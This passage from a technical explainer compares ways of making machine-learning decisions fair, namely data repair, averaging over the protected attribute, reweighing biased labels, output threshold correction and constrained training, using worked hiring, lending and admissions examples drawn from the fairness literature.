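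Unlike reweighing, this repair requires knowing each new applicant's sex, because the applicant's experience has to go through the same sex-dependent conversion before it is fed to the model. The repaired values are also untrue, since the woman with seven years of experience is now recorded as having 8.5. As the first section explained, combinations of columns can still reveal the attribute when columns are repaired one at a time.

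Learned representations transform the columns of the data together. In the version Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, an algorithm creates a small set of typical applicants, called prototypes, and describes each real applicant by how closely they resemble each prototype. It chooses the prototypes to meet three goals. The two groups should resemble each prototype equally on average, the description should preserve as much as possible of the original features, and it should still predict the label. Later models receive only the description. Equal average resemblance guarantees only that the groups have the same average on any score that adds up the resemblances with fixed weights. The groups can still have different shares of people scoring above a threshold.

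Removing all information about the protected attribute from the features guarantees demographic parity, but Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that it reduces accuracy too much. They measure dependence as the maximum correlation between any function of the features and any function of the attribute. A model's prediction is one function of the features, so its correlation with the attribute can't exceed that maximum and may be far below it. For example, height is a strong predictor of sex, but if a model for hiring programmers gives height no weight, removing the information about sex from height doesn't make its predictions fairer.

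Sohn and colleagues therefore change the data only as far as needed to weaken the link between the attribute and the predictions of a model trained on them. But the organisation preparing the data may pass them on to others, who will train their own models. According to Sohn and colleagues, earlier targeted methods had no guarantees for such models. They derive conditions under which fairness improves in these later models as well. A data holder who knows nothing about the later models can either rely on these conditional guarantees or remove all information about the attribute, which makes the data less useful.

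### Training with the attribute and then averaging over it

Both kinds of feature change are meant to stop proxies from revealing the attribute. Another approach leaves the proxies unchanged but makes sure that using them no longer helps the model fit the training data.

Deleting the protected attribute makes features correlated with it more useful for the model's predictions. When Kamiran and Calders deleted the attribute from four datasets, a decision tree's gap between groups halved on one dataset, but shrank by less than a sixth or not at all on the other three. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) instead proposed training the model with the attribute and removing its influence afterwards.

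The developer first trains an ordinary model on all the columns, including sex. To score an applicant, the developer runs this model twice, once with sex set to male and once with it set to female, and leaves the other columns unchanged. The final score is a weighted average of the two results. The weights, such as the shares of men and women in the data, are the same for everyone, so the calculation doesn't use the applicant's actual sex.

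Trained on the employer's records, the full model gives any applicant a score of 0.67 as a man and 0.25 as a woman, with or without a career break. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5 for everyone. When the employer deleted sex from the records, applicants with a break scored 0.32 and those without one scored 0.61. The break has no influence in the averaged model because the full model included sex, which accounted directly for the managers' preference.

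The difference is clearer when some features are relevant to the job. UMass' *How to train models that do not propagate discrimination?*, a plain-language account of the method, gives the example of a company whose past hiring favoured one race. The company's records show each applicant's race, whether they have a two-year or a four-year degree, and whether their college was public or private. Suppose the managers gave everyone 40 points, added 20 for a four-year degree and 20 for being white, and ignored the type of college. Half of all applicants are white, but the share is 80% among those from private colleges and 20% among those from public ones. Degree length is unrelated to race or type of college.

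A model trained without race gives 12 points for attending a private college, because applicants from private colleges are 60 percentage points more likely to be white, and white applicants received 20 extra points. The averaged model gives everyone 50 points, plus 20 for a four-year degree and nothing for the type of college. Even if degree length did correlate with race, a four-year degree would still be worth 20 points, so the method doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. UMass presents this as an advantage over methods that force equal rates, because those would also suppress the influence of a degree that matters for the job.

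Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, proved that averaging can recover the rule that fair managers would have used, apart from a constant that is the same for everyone. The proof requires plenty of data, a model of a suitable form, and discrimination that only adds or subtracts an amount for each group. Nobody has to know how large that amount is or whether there was any discrimination.

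The proof doesn't cover other patterns. Suppose the managers had given white applicants 20 points for a four-year degree and everyone else none. The averaged model would give everyone with a degree 10 points, half of what white applicants got from the managers. Averaging also doesn't correct earlier discrimination, such as in who got to go to college. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest first cleaning the affected features in a similar way, but someone has to decide which features are affected.

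One test of the method trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The training data mislabelled half the blond men as "not blond", and coloured boxes in the corners of each picture marked the person's gender. When its predictions were averaged over the two markings, the network did nearly as well on the true labels as one trained on correct data. A network trained without the markings apparently used face and hair shape as proxies for gender, and did badly on blond men. But on two common datasets of reoffending and credit records, averaging performed much like deleting the protected attribute. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how good the available proxies are.

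The method's developers classify it as post-processing because the averaging comes after training. But it only works on a model trained with the attribute, so an employer can't apply it to a purchased model that was trained without it.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

Averaging treats every feature other than the protected attribute as legitimate unless the developer intervenes. In causal repair, the developer decides in advance whether each feature is legitimate, and the protected attribute may then affect the outcome only through the legitimate features.

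Earlier versions usually required a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others, and few organisations have one for their data. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, dispense with the graph. The user only sorts the columns into protected attributes, forbidden features that carry sensitive information, permitted features, and others that have nothing to do with the protected attributes. The method then aims for this distribution:

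P(all columns except the label) × P(label | permitted and unrelated columns)

All the relationships among the applicants' features stay as they were, and only the way the label depends on them changes.

Zheng and colleagues use the example of an employer of manual workers that favoured men at every level of physical strength, a permitted feature. The following figures are invented to fit that example, with the same totals as before.

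| | Strong: hires / applicants | Not strong: hires / applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 32 / 40 | 8 / 20 |
| Women | 5 / 10 | 5 / 30 |
| Together | 37 / 50 = 74% | 13 / 50 = 26% |

In the repaired table, 74% of strong applicants and 26% of the others have the favourable label, whatever their sex. Men's selection rate falls from 67% to 58% and women's rises from 25% to 38%. The impact ratio is 0.66, still below the four-fifths threshold, but the remaining gap arises because a larger share of men are strong applicants, and the method treats that gap as justified.

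Not all of it may be justified. In the original records, being strong raised a man's chance of being hired by 40 percentage points and a woman's by 33. In the repaired table, it raises everyone's chance by 48 points. Strong applicants are mostly men, so the larger effect of strength includes part of the managers' preference for men. Averaging over sex would give a difference of 37 points. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra had raised this objection to causal methods in general. They argued that if there is no limit on how much influence can pass through a permitted feature, that feature can be used to discriminate, as postcodes were when banks refused loans to Black neighbourhoods.

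CausalPre also improves on earlier repairs that only enforce statistical independence between columns. Those repairs can produce a table in which every man is strong and every woman is weak, which satisfies the condition but is absurd. Keeping the full pattern of features avoids this but takes a lot of computation. Twenty attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, so Zheng and colleagues approximate the pattern from small overlapping groups of attributes.

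The guarantee depends on causal assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. One is faithfulness, the assumption that attributes that look independent in the data do so because of the causal structure, not because two influences happen to cancel out. Another is that the later model closely follows the distribution of its training data. The most important decision is which attributes the user marks as permitted. If strength has little to do with the job, marking it as permitted will preserve the disparity and classify it as fair.

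### When a correction makes the model more accurate

Developers usually expect fairness to cost accuracy, and Kamiran and Calders calculated how much. Starting from a perfect classifier and keeping the number of favourable decisions fixed, the loss is

loss of accuracy = 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) × reduction in the gap

For the employer this is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.417 = 0.2, or 20 of the 100 decisions, which are the 20 labels that relabelling changed. The formula counts every departure from the records as a mistake. But if the managers turned down ten qualified women and hired ten unqualified men, all 20 changes could be corrections, and accuracy would go up.

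Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this happens. In their model, the records are accurate for the advantaged group and biased against the disadvantaged one. They assume that the best possible rule would select the same share of both groups and have the same error rate, η, in both (some people fail despite good credentials). They also assume unlimited data.

The first kind of bias is that successful members of the disadvantaged group are missing from the data. For example, the best rule might select 90 women, of whom 60 would succeed and 30 would fail. If only one in three of the successful women is in the data, it contains 20 successes and 30 failures, and the model makes the fewest errors by rejecting all such women. Giving each success a weight of 3 restores the balance of 60 to 30, so the model learns the best rule.

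The second kind is mislabelling, in which the records show some qualified women as unqualified. Weights can correct this too, if they raise the women's share of favourable labels to the men's. In the employer's case, this means giving hired women six times the weight of rejected women and leaving the men's weights unchanged, so that 67% of both groups have the favourable label. Kamiran and Calders' method gives hired women three times the weight of rejected women and brings both groups to 50%. The first set of weights is right if the managers judged men accurately and women too harshly, and the second if they also judged men too generously, but the table doesn't show which they did.

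Reweighing can fail when both kinds of bias occur together. Suppose 30 of 120 women are qualified, the same share as among men. Two thirds of the unqualified women never enter the records, and managers mislabel half of the qualified ones. The table then contains 60 women, of whom 15 (25%) have a favourable label. This matches the men's share, so reweighing changes nothing. But only half of the 30 qualified women have a favourable label, so the model fits the labels equally well whether it selects all 30 or rejects every woman. With slightly more bias, rejecting every woman fits the labels better.

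A constraint during training can still recover the best rule. Equal opportunity, which is half of equalized odds, requires only equal true positive rates. When favourable labels disappear at random, those that remain are still a fair sample of the successful women, so the best rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased data. And a model that rejects every woman would also have to reject every man, which causes many errors in the larger, accurately recorded group. Blum and Stangl proved that this recovers the best rule if

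(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, β₁ and β₀ are the shares of the group's successful and unsuccessful members who appear in the data, and ν is the share of the group's favourable labels that the managers flipped. Rejecting everyone looks best if the first condition fails, and accepting everyone looks best if the second fails. When the group is a quarter of the population, both conditions hold for any amount of bias as long as η is below one third. For the employer, with 40% women, the limit on η is one sixth.

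| Correction | Successes missing | Successes mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Recovers the best rule | Recovers it | Can fail |
| Training with equal opportunity | Recovers it under the conditions | Recovers it under the conditions | Recovers it under the conditions |
| Training with equalized odds | Recovers it under the conditions | Fails | Fails |

Equalized odds fails under mislabelling because some qualified women are recorded as unqualified. When the best rule selects them, they look like false positives, so the constraint excludes that rule. Demographic parity did badly in Blum and Stangl's examples, but Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, later found the exact conditions under which it works. They also showed that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that they remain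 sufficient if the error rate varies from person to person but stays below a fixed limit. They proved similar results for other populations and families of models, provided that the most accurate model is already fair and, in a technical sense, robust.

Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy the fairness criterion and that the people who recorded the labels tried to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their bias allowed. If the criterion is demographic parity, the bias then multiplies the odds of a favourable label by the same factor for everyone in a group. With a factor of one third, a woman whose fair chance of a favourable label was 75% (odds of 3 to 1) had a recorded chance of 50%, and one whose fair chance was 50% had a recorded chance of 25%. Weighting the training examples to triple the women's odds recovers the fair chances.

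They proved that training on biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how often each kind of applicant appears. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible model approaches the truth as the data grow, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. With ten features, halving their bound on the error takes about 17 million times as much data, unless the features vary in fewer dimensions.

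Researchers tested reweighting on images of handwritten digits, for which they knew the true labels. After they changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", a model trained without reweighting was right on 88.2% of the test images. Reweighting the training images raised this to 96.2%, compared with 97.9% for a model trained on the correct labels. However, the researchers told the procedure that "2" should make up 10% of the predictions, and an employer would lack such information. Nobody knows the true labels for most real records, so one can't measure such an improvement on them.

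If the bias has another form, the correction may be only partly right. Suppose half of all women are qualified, and the managers recorded half of the women's favourable labels as unfavourable, regardless of who the woman was. Tripling the odds still puts each woman on the correct side of a 0.5 threshold. But a woman with a 75% chance of being qualified has a 37.5% chance of a favourable recorded label, which the correction raises to only 64%, so the scores would mislead an employer that used another threshold.

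Reweighting works less well if the bias depends on another feature. If the managers had rejected every woman with a career break, however qualified, the records would contain no hired woman with a break to give extra weight to. A model that considered both sex and career breaks would still reject such women.

The assumption of equal underlying rates matters most. Blum and Stangl admit that it may not always be realistic, and defend it for cases such as those where two groups commit an offence about equally often but police arrest one group far more. The assumption fails in Kamiran and Calders' example of a lender, where some borrowers can rely on their families if they lose their jobs. The repayment records are correct, and ethnicity improves the predictions because it correlates with this family support, which the lender can't observe. Removing ethnicity's influence therefore makes the model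 less accurate, though Kamiran and Calders point out that the law and ethics may require it anyway.

### Why more data is a different remedy

Developers often respond to poor results for a group by collecting more data about it. Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu distinguish between having too few examples of a group and having discriminatory labels for it. Collecting more examples helps with the first problem, but it doesn't help with the second if they come from the same source.

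With 40 women in the table, the estimate of their hiring rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 4,000 women, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, but the estimate would still reflect the managers' 25% hiring rate for women.

Weights and duplicates have the opposite limitation. They can offset a bias in the labels, but they add no information. After reweighing, the model still has only ten CVs of successful women to learn from, though each now counts double. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 40 reweighed women provide about as much information as 30 unweighted ones. A group that is both scarce and mislabelled therefore needs more records as well as a correction for the biased labels.

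New records can also supply successes that are missing from the data, but only if their source doesn't omit the same people. For mislabelled cases, the employer could either ask independent assessors to review the old applications or change the outcome that the model predicts, as developers have done in health care.

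## How output correction works, and when it is optimal

An employer that has bought a finished scoring model can still choose how to use its scores. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both equalized odds and the standard correction method. To set up the correction, the employer needs past cases with known scores, groups and outcomes. After that, it needs only each applicant's score and group.

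### Bringing the groups to a common point

At any threshold, each group has a true positive rate (the share of its qualified members who score above the threshold) and a false positive rate (the share of its unqualified members who do). Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives each group a curve that runs from (0, 0), where the employer selects nobody, to (1, 1), where it selects everyone.

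Equalized odds requires the groups to be at the same point on this plot. If their curves cross at a useful point, one threshold for each group is enough. Often they don't, because the score predicts better for one group than the other. The employer then has to make some decisions at random.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified, another 100 of each are not, and the model answers only yes or no.

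| | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 68 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Men | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Men after correction | 68 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

In the last row, the employer hires every man the model selects and a random fifth of the men it rejects. This adds 8 of the 40 rejected qualified men and 18 of the 90 rejected unqualified ones. The error rate for men rises from 25% to 30%, which is the rate for women.

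With a full score, the employer can set two thresholds for a group. It accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and accepts those in between with a fixed probability. This makes every point between the group's curve and the diagonal available, including points on straight lines that bridge any dents in the curve. Call this region D for the group. The best common point is the solution of

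minimise P(Y = 0) × c₁ × FPR + P(Y = 1) × c₂ × (1 − TPR)

subject to (FPR, TPR) lying in D for every group

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates shared by all groups, c₁ is the cost of selecting an unqualified person, and c₂ is the cost of rejecting a qualified one. The employer chooses the error rates with the lowest expected cost among those it can achieve in every group. With both costs equal to 1, the example gives 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.30. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, a linear program finds the four numbers needed, which are the probabilities of hiring someone for each combination of group and model answer.

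The common point can't lie above any group's curve, so the group with the worst predictions limits accuracy for everyone. Equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, is less restrictive. If the curves have no gaps, one fixed threshold for each group achieves it without randomness.

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much these rules would cost a hypothetical lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 for people in four racial groups. The lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account.

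| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among applicants who would not have defaulted, Black applicants were much less likely than white applicants to qualify under a single threshold for everyone. Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender can't take advantage of the score's better predictions for white applicants. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive, since the lender loses money through poor predictions for a minority and can pay for better data, which the applicants can't do. But equalized odds also makes the lender more cautious, so reliable borrowers of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

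### Why a good score is enough

Correcting the outputs may look like a poor substitute for training a fair model. Hardt and colleagues proved that nothing is lost if the score is the best possible one, meaning the true probability of the favourable outcome given a person's features and group:

r*(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Some correction of this score is at least as accurate as any other predictor that satisfies equalized odds, however the developer trained it.

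The proof starts with any fair predictor that uses all the features. A new procedure replaces each applicant's file with the file of a random person from the same group with the same best score, then applies the fair predictor to it. Among people with the same group and score, the other features carry no further information about the outcome, so the swap leaves each group's true and false positive rates unchanged. The new procedure needs only the applicant's score and group, so it is an output correction.

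Real scores only approximate the best one. To measure the difference, take the share of people who score above a threshold, separately for each combination of group and outcome, and compare the real score with the best one. Let d be the largest difference over all thresholds and combinations. If no error costs more than 1, then

expected loss after correction ≤ lowest expected loss of any fair predictor + 2√2 × d

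If d is 0.01, the corrected score is at most 0.028 worse than the best fair predictor. That best predictor uses the same features, so if the features are poor, even a nearly optimal predictor can still predict badly. Hardt and colleagues therefore advise developers to invest in better features and more data first, and to correct the outputs only when that is no longer possible.

### A population in which correction fails

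A year later, Woodworth and colleagues concluded that correcting a model afterwards is not enough. In their counterexample, half the population is qualified. The protected attribute matches the outcome for 90% of people, and one other feature, say a test result, matches it for 80%. Among people with the same outcome, the test result is unrelated to the group. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are as follows.

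| Group and test result | People | Qualified | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, passed | 370 | 360 | 0.97 |
| Group 1, failed | 130 | 90 | 0.69 |
| Group 0, passed | 130 | 40 | 0.31 |
| Group 0, failed | 370 | 10 | 0.03 |

The most accurate yes-or-no model selects everyone with a score above 0.5, which is everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. It makes 100 errors, or 10%, and doesn't use the test.

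If the employer keeps only these yes-or-no answers and tries to correct them, it can learn only each person's group from them, which it already knew. It can therefore only select some fraction of each group at random. Qualified and unqualified members of a group then have the same chance of being selected, and equalized odds requires that chance to be the same in both groups. Whatever fraction the employer chooses, it gets half the decisions wrong. Selecting everyone who passed the test also satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group, but gets only 20% of the decisions wrong.

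This is consistent with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which is about scores. If the employer has the four scores in the table, it can set a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0. It then selects exactly the people who passed the test, and the error rate is 20%. The loss came from reducing the four scores to two answers before correcting.

Woodworth and colleagues accept that correction works in such cases. A developer with unlimited data and no restriction on the model gets the best possible score by minimising the squared difference between score and outcome. Other methods, such as minimising the hinge loss, don't preserve this score. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which trains a model to give the likelier answer rather than to estimate a probability, and the counterexample applies to it too. A vendor that supplies only "hire" or "reject" also leaves its customers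 without the score.

Their more practical objection is that nobody has unlimited data. With limited data, developers restrict the model to keep it from fitting noise, and the restriction can remove information needed for the correction. Suppose the model may use only one input. The attribute predicts better than the test, so the best model uses the attribute and gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1, with an average squared error of 0.09. A model based on the test would give scores of 0.8 and 0.2, with an error of 0.16. But correcting the more accurate model forces everyone's score to 0.5, and the error rises to 0.25. The same can happen if the developer limits the total size of the model's weights, which is a routine precaution.

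In this population the developer could have avoided the problem by leaving the attribute out of the inputs. That would not help if the model could use a postcode that revealed the group equally well.

Woodworth and colleagues also found a case in which correction loses nothing even though the model is restricted. The model is linear, minimises squared error and has no limit on its weights. The fairness criterion is weaker than equalized odds and constrains only the correlations between the score, the attribute and the outcome. The best fair linear score is then a fixed combination of the best ordinary linear score and the attribute, so the employer can calculate it without seeing any other feature. Restricting the model therefore does harm only if it removes information that a fair rule would use.

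These counterexamples prove that correction can fail badly, but not that it often does on real data. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used method of constrained training and compares it with correction on four real datasets. Correction was sometimes less accurate than constrained training with a similar disparity.

### Putting the constraint into the training

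Constrained training looks for the most accurate model among those that meet a fairness condition. Agarwal and colleagues do this with ordinary training software, by treating the problem as a game between two players. One player chooses a model and tries to minimise

error rate + Σ λₖ × (violation of condition k)

The other player sets the penalties λₖ and raises them for conditions that the model violates. Each time the penalties change, the first player trains a new model. The procedure stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.

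In the population of 1,000, suppose the training loss includes a penalty of λ for each unit of difference in true positive rates and in false positive rates. Selecting by group gives a total loss of 0.1 + 2λ, because both differences are 1. Selecting by test result gives a loss of 0.2, because both differences are zero. When λ exceeds 0.05, selecting by test result has the lower loss, so training finds this rule, which correcting yes-or-no answers could not do.

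For demographic parity, the penalties amount to a discount for selecting members of one group and a surcharge for selecting members of the other. The two cancel out over the whole population. If 40% of applicants are women and selecting a woman costs 0.3 less, selecting a man costs 0.2 more. The training software receives these costs as weights on the examples:

| | Hired in the records | Rejected in the records |
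|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Men | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Each round is therefore a kind of reweighing, but its weights depend on the current model's predictions as well as the labels. A discount larger than 1 would change a rejected woman's label to "hired", as relabelling does.

The output is usually a collection of models. For each applicant, the employer picks one at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows its decision. So two identical applicants can get different decisions, as they can under a randomised output correction. If there are only two groups, the developer can instead try a range of penalties and keep a single model, but that model will be somewhat less accurate or less fair.

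For most common families of models, the error rate is within about 1/√n of the lowest that any fair mixture of those models could achieve, where n is the number of training examples. Under demographic parity, the difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples from that group. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the approach to decisions with more than two outcomes.

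These guarantees assume that the training software finds the best model for any given weights, which no known method can always do quickly. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, any method for finding a nearly optimal linear model whose decisions roughly satisfy equalized odds takes exponential time in the worst case. In practice, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and decision trees, which train quickly but don't always produce the best model.

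Woodworth and colleagues recommend training a model under an approximate constraint on half the data, then using the other half to correct its outputs for any remaining gap between the groups. If the two groups' true positive rates differ by at most α after training, and their false positive rates do too, the best exact correction raises the error rate by at most α. One correction within this limit gives each group the worse of the two true positive rates and the worse of the two false positive rates. A remaining gap of 5 percentage points therefore lowers accuracy by at most 5 points. The model that selected by group had a gap of 100 points, so the limit was useless in that case.

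The correction is worth making even after constrained training, because a flexible model can satisfy the constraint on its training data and violate it on new people. The violation can be larger when the family of models is more flexible. The developer chooses only four probabilities in the correction, so the violation that remains depends on the amount of data and not on the model's flexibility.

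### Rewriting the inputs

A theorem appears to support intervening earlier still. In *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021) compared what they call pre-processing and post-processing of a fixed yes-or-no classifier. They proved that every post-processor has a matching pre-processor, with the same accuracy and disparity, if and only if the classifier is certain to accept at least one possible input and certain to reject at least one other.

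Their pre-processor changes each applicant's file before it reaches the finished classifier, rather than changing the training data, as the term usually implies. Suppose output correction would give a man a 20% chance of being hired. 20% of the time, the pre-processor replaces his file with one that the classifier always accepts, and otherwise with one that it always rejects. His chance of being hired is still 20%, but the pre-processor's choice of file now determines the decision.

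Khodadadian and colleagues also give conditions under which the most accurate pre-processor has both a lower error rate and a smaller disparity than the most accurate post-processor. One sufficient condition is that some members of the disadvantaged group are more likely than not to be qualified but do not have the set of features that the classifier is most likely to accept. The advantage comes from assuming that the pre-processor has access to all of a person's features and their group, while the post-processor has access only to the group and the classifier's yes-or-no answer.

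Suppose that, in the population of 1,000, the classifier selects people by a postcode that reveals their group exactly. Someone who can see the test results can enter a group 1 postcode for everyone who passed and a group 0 postcode for everyone who failed. The classifier then selects the people who passed, with an error rate of 20%. Someone who sees only the classifier's answers and the groups is left with an error rate of 50%.

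If the post-processor had the best possible score instead, the advantage would disappear. A pre-processor and a classifier together form a rule that uses a person's features and group, and Hardt and colleagues proved that no such rule satisfying equalized odds can be more accurate than the best correction of that score. So although the theorem shows how much someone can lose by correcting bare decisions, it gives no reason to prefer reweighing or relabelling to output correction.

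With enough information, intervening before, during or after training can lead to the same result. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the most accurate fair classifier for a broad class of criteria and shows how to approximate it by resampling the training data, weighting errors differently by group during training, or setting group thresholds afterwards. The choice then depends largely on what the developer can change.

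### The order of people within a group

Agarwal and colleagues' method, like most methods of preventing discrimination, lets the employer apply one formula to everyone without knowing anyone's sex. Lipton and colleagues argued in 2018 that this apparent neutrality has a hidden drawback. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) restates their objection with the example of a model that equalises the rates for men and women by favouring academic sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning.

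Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university, which scores their research records. The men average 60 points and the women 54. Eighty of the men work in machine learning and 20 in human-computer interaction, while 20 of the women work in machine learning and 80 in human-computer interaction. A formula that can't use sex can still equalize the averages by adding 10 points to the score of everyone in human-computer interaction. That raises the women's average by 8 points and the men's by 2, so both become 62.

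| | Original score | Bonus for the sub-field | 6 points for every woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in machine learning | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| Woman in human-computer interaction | 61 | 71 | 67 |
| Man in human-computer interaction | 61 | 71 | 61 |

The bonus ranks a woman with 70 points below a woman and a man with 61 each, though the sub-field is unrelated to the quality of their research. It also penalises women who enter the male-dominated sub-field, so over time it could reinforce the pattern that caused the problem. Adding 6 points to every woman's score, which is the same as setting a threshold 6 points lower for women, makes the averages equal without changing the order among women or among men.

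If the score is accurate, keeping the order within each group is also the most accurate choice. Suppose the university must admit 30 men and 30 women. The 30 highest-scoring people in each group are the most likely to succeed, so no other choice of 30 and 30 has a higher expected number of successes. A formula that can't use sex can match this choice if other features reveal everyone's sex, but then it still treats men and women differently. If those features reveal sex only partly, as in the example, the formula favors people who resemble the typical member of a group. Lipton and colleagues therefore prefer to use the attribute openly.

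Defenders of constrained training can reply that setting separate thresholds for each group means treating people with equal scores differently, which anti-discrimination law may forbid. The correction in the population of 1,000 goes further, rejecting people in group 1 who have a 69% chance of being qualified and accepting people in group 0 who have a 31% chance. This doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%. The constrained model makes exactly the same decisions, but it does so by selecting everyone by the test result, a single rule that the employer can give a rejected applicant a reason for.

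A stronger reply is that thresholds keep the order of a biased score, which is desirable only if that order is right. Suppose an employer has 40 female applicants, 8 without a career break and 32 with one, and half of each group is qualified. The managers hired 4 of the 8 women without a break but only 6 of the 32 with one. A model trained on these decisions gives women without a break a score of 0.5 and women with one a score of 0.19. If the employer lowers the threshold for women in order to hire 20 of them, it takes all 8 without a break and a random 12 of the 32 with one. A qualified woman without a break is certain to be hired, while an equally qualified woman with one has a 37.5% chance. A training constraint that compared only men with women wouldn't necessarily prevent this either. The employer would need better labels, or a constraint that treated women with career breaks as a separate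 group.

Someone who has only scores, groups and outcomes can't tell whether the score needs correcting. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two invented lending scenarios. In the first, a borrower's financial activity predicts repayment equally well in both groups, and the best score adds or subtracts a point according to the borrower's group. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, and the score is the borrower's wealth, which is higher on average in one group. The scores, groups and outcomes follow exactly the same statistical pattern in both scenarios, so the correction is also the same, which is to take a point from one group and give a point to the other. This removes a penalty for group membership in the first scenario but adds an adjustment for group membership in the second, where the score had none. Telling the scenarios apart requires knowing what the features mean, which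 the employer may not know for an opaque model.

Thresholds also depend on correct records of who belongs to which group. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the records give the wrong sex for a random quarter of each. The standard threshold would select 60% of men and 20% of women, and a lower one would select 80% of men and 40% of women. The employer applies the lower threshold to everyone recorded as a woman.

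| | Recorded as men | Recorded as women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual men | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Actual women | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

According to the records, the selection rates are equal. In reality they differ by 30 percentage points, compared with 40 before the correction. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, studied errors of this kind because they can be introduced deliberately, by replacing some answers with random ones to protect people's privacy. They proved that if a model doesn't use the recorded attribute as an input and treats the recorded groups exactly equally, it also treats the actual groups equally. But if there is a small gap between the recorded groups, the real gap is larger, and with a quarter of the records wrong, as here, it is twice as large.

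Their solution follows the two steps of Woodworth and colleagues. The developer first trains a model with Agarwal and colleagues' method, using the recorded groups, and then corrects its outputs with a version of Hardt and colleagues' method that allows for errors in the records. This requires knowing how often the records are wrong. A developer who added the random answers knows the rate exactly, but one who inferred people's sex or race from their names would have to estimate it.

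## Benchmark comparisons of data, training and output methods

Output correction loses nothing if the model's score is the best possible one, but can fail badly if the score is poor. Only experiments can show whether real models' scores are good enough. Most researchers have worked on data or training methods instead. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Hort and colleagues that found 123 publications on data methods, 212 on training methods and 56 on output methods. As late as June 2026, Ferrara wrote that training methods typically achieve the best trade-off.

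Early comparisons didn't establish which type of method works best. In 2019, Friedler and colleagues found that results depended on how they split the data into training and test sets. Biswas and Rajan tested methods on top-rated models from Kaggle, a data science competition site, and data methods performed well. In 2021, Hort and colleagues proposed that a method should at least do better than changing a model's decisions at random until the gap between groups closes. In *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues reviewed such studies and found no method that worked well in every case.

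Many of these studies also used the same few datasets. A popular one, German Credit, covers 1,000 people from the 1970s, and errors in its coding make it impossible to determine a person's sex.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that two errors had made output correction look worse than it was. One was that researchers usually corrected outputs until the groups' error rates were exactly equal, but compared the result with data and training methods that left a gap. Leaving a small gap adds fewer errors than closing it completely. In the last section's example of a yes-or-no model, exact equality raised the overall error rate from 27.5% to 30%. If the employer tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points, it needs to hire only 14% of the rejected men instead of 20%, and the overall error rate is 29.3%. A training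 method that left a 5-point gap could therefore look 0.7 points more accurate than output correction without being any better.

The other error was to compare methods built on different models. If someone adds a fairness constraint to a strong learning algorithm, corrects the outputs of a weak one, and compares the results, the difference may come entirely from the algorithms.

To remove the first error, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of output correction that allows a chosen gap. It sets a threshold for each group to minimise errors, subject to

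|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b)| ≤ r

for both outcomes y and every pair of groups a and b. With r = 0 this is equalized odds. With r = 0.05 the true positive rates may differ by up to 5 points, and so may the false positive rates.

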